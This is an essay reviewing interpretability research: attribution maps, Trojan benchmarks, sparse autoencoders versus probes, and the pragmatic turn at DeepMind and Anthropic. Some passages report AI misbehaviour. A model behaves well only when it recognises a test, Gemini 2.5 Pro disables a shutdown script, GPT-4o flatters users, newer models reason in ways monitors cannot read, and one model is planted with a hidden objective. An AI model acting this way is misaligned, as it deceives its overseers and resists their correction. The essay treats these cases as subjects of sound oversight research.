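Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A map can contain evidence of a fault without leading people to the right decision. When the model relied on backgrounds, most participants said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended selling the model. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's.

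Sky and bamboo are also easy to recognise as a fault once a map highlights them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which Adebayo also worked on, concludes that explanations often confirm a suspected shortcut but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. An analyst who already suspects the label can check whether the map marks it, or collect pictures of labels to build a concept activation vector. Someone who has never thought of the label may dismiss a bright corner as noise. The caption experiment with concept activation vectors had left this problem open.

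### From Trojans to hidden objectives

Stephen Casper used planted faults in the debate about mechanistic interpretability. In the 2023 interview, he and Filan discussed a benchmark he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, faults planted in a model and activated by a hidden trigger. A tool passes if it helps someone discover the trigger. The benchmark's image classifiers had triggers that people could recognise, but feature attribution often failed to reveal them, even on images that contained the trigger.

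In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Because the teams did not know what to look for, the exercise was closer to searching for unknown faults than a test in which the analyst already suspects a particular fault.

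The test was still easier than a real audit might be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that the teams received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious documents used to create the hidden goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A company investigating a real model might have no such documents. The researchers nevertheless considered it a good test, and counted the discovery of the hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

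### Autoencoders against simpler tools

When researchers already know which concept they want, sparse autoencoders have much stronger competition. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built from autoencoder features with ordinary probes in four difficult conditions:

- few training examples
- one class much rarer than the other
- some wrong labels
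- test data that differ from the training data

A classifier can easily learn the wrong thing in these conditions, so features that already match human concepts ought to help. Autoencoder features did help on some datasets, but when two equally good methods are compared on many datasets, each will do better on some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether choosing a method for each dataset gave better results when the options included autoencoders as well as ordinary methods. They found no consistent improvement.

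Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had predicted that classifiers using a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was largely false and that results were also poor for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The team reduced its work on autoencoders.

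It also blamed its own measurements. For months, researchers had compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant in practice. The autoencoders had improved on a measure that nobody had shown to predict usefulness, which was the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised about formal measures.

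One reason for the failure on unfamiliar data may be that a feature's meaning depends on the text used to find it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations and that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. It also describes features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, that helped with a programming task. The DeepMind team cites another partial exception, in which autoencoder features seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

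*AxBench* had found the same weakness in steering, where prompting outperformed autoencoders. These comparisons are consistent with the success in the audit, because an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for. When researchers can already name a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe instead.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up the aim of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which give objective feedback on current models. A proxy task can still be about understanding. Predicting the effect of an intervention would qualify, because the prediction can be wrong.

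Their main example came from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour before release and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. DeepMind's researchers caution that the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. They do not think this happened, but the experiment needs to rule it out. Autoencoders did not beat the simple vector, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also uses this result to argue for practical tests.

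The programme recommends trying the easiest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

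Researchers can optimise for a proxy task and lose sight of the goal. A lie detector that recognises sentences such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives without writing such sentences. The DeepMind researchers therefore recommend repeatedly checking whether success on the task would still be evidence of progress on the real problem.

They thank Been Kim, Casper and Christopher Potts, among others, for making many of the same points earlier. Kim co-wrote the 2017 proposal to judge explanations by tasks, so mechanistic interpretability at least partly inherited that idea.

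### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action.

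The reasons differ from DeepMind's. The Gemini investigation succeeded because the model wrote down useful reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, written reasoning will reveal less, and researchers will need to inspect activations to answer questions they could once answer by reading it. Lindsey's team also studies the basic science of how models think and generalise.

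### The case for basic science

A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that researchers who demand such predictions may miss the most important discoveries. The DeepMind researchers agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do so because they enjoy it. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is leading anywhere. Their estimate of the balance is a judgement, and they acknowledge disagreement within the team.

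Potts (2025) had answered several doubts about the field a few months earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some skeptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that biologists study complex systems they did not build, while AI researchers designed theirs. Others say that AI is engineering and needs results more than theories. Potts compares this to telling structural engineers that they don't need models of wind.

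Potts gives counterexamples to the complaint that interpretability has not improved models. Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in another type of language model. Potts also counts informal studies of attention and of how transformers represent word order. Defining interpretability this broadly makes its record look better, because much of this work did not use the specialised methods that sceptics criticise.

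Potts considers safety the hardest objection and concedes that the field still lacked a success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company changed its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. If personally responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, described four months later, is close to the success story Potts said was lacking, because it exposed a failure of the behavioural tests themselves.

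Potts also advised the field to rely less on AI safety as its purpose, but DeepMind and Anthropic have since tied their work more closely to safety. Researchers also disagree about the technical outlook, which Cammarata considers far better than many of them feared.

Lee and colleagues offer a standard that could apply whether a researcher starts from curiosity or a practical problem. A claim about a model's internals should be possible to disprove, hold up when others repeat the work, and predict what the model will do. In their example, a neuron makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is male, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from a profession. Testing the neuron on new sentences where being a doctor and being male don't coincide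 would show which claim is right.

### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Most researchers still don't test whether their explanations help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the three main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. In the earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, one paper in five included a test of its explanations on users. The samples differ too much to show a decline, but they give no sign of improvement.

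The language model's answers matched the researchers' in 22 of 25 checks (88%). With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%, so the survey's percentages are approximate. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The papers came from both communities. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, appeared in 31% of them, mechanistic interpretability in 19% and feature attribution in 18%, with some overlap. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as helping someone. They exempt research whose main goal is to understand how networks work, so the lack of a user study is not a fault in every paper.

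Practitioners were more positive. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said moderately. But 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. More chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand.

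They also consider the argument that useful methods often come before good theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress because each better method made more accurate predictions. Explainability researchers have no comparable measure, so they could keep producing new methods without knowing whether the latest are any better.
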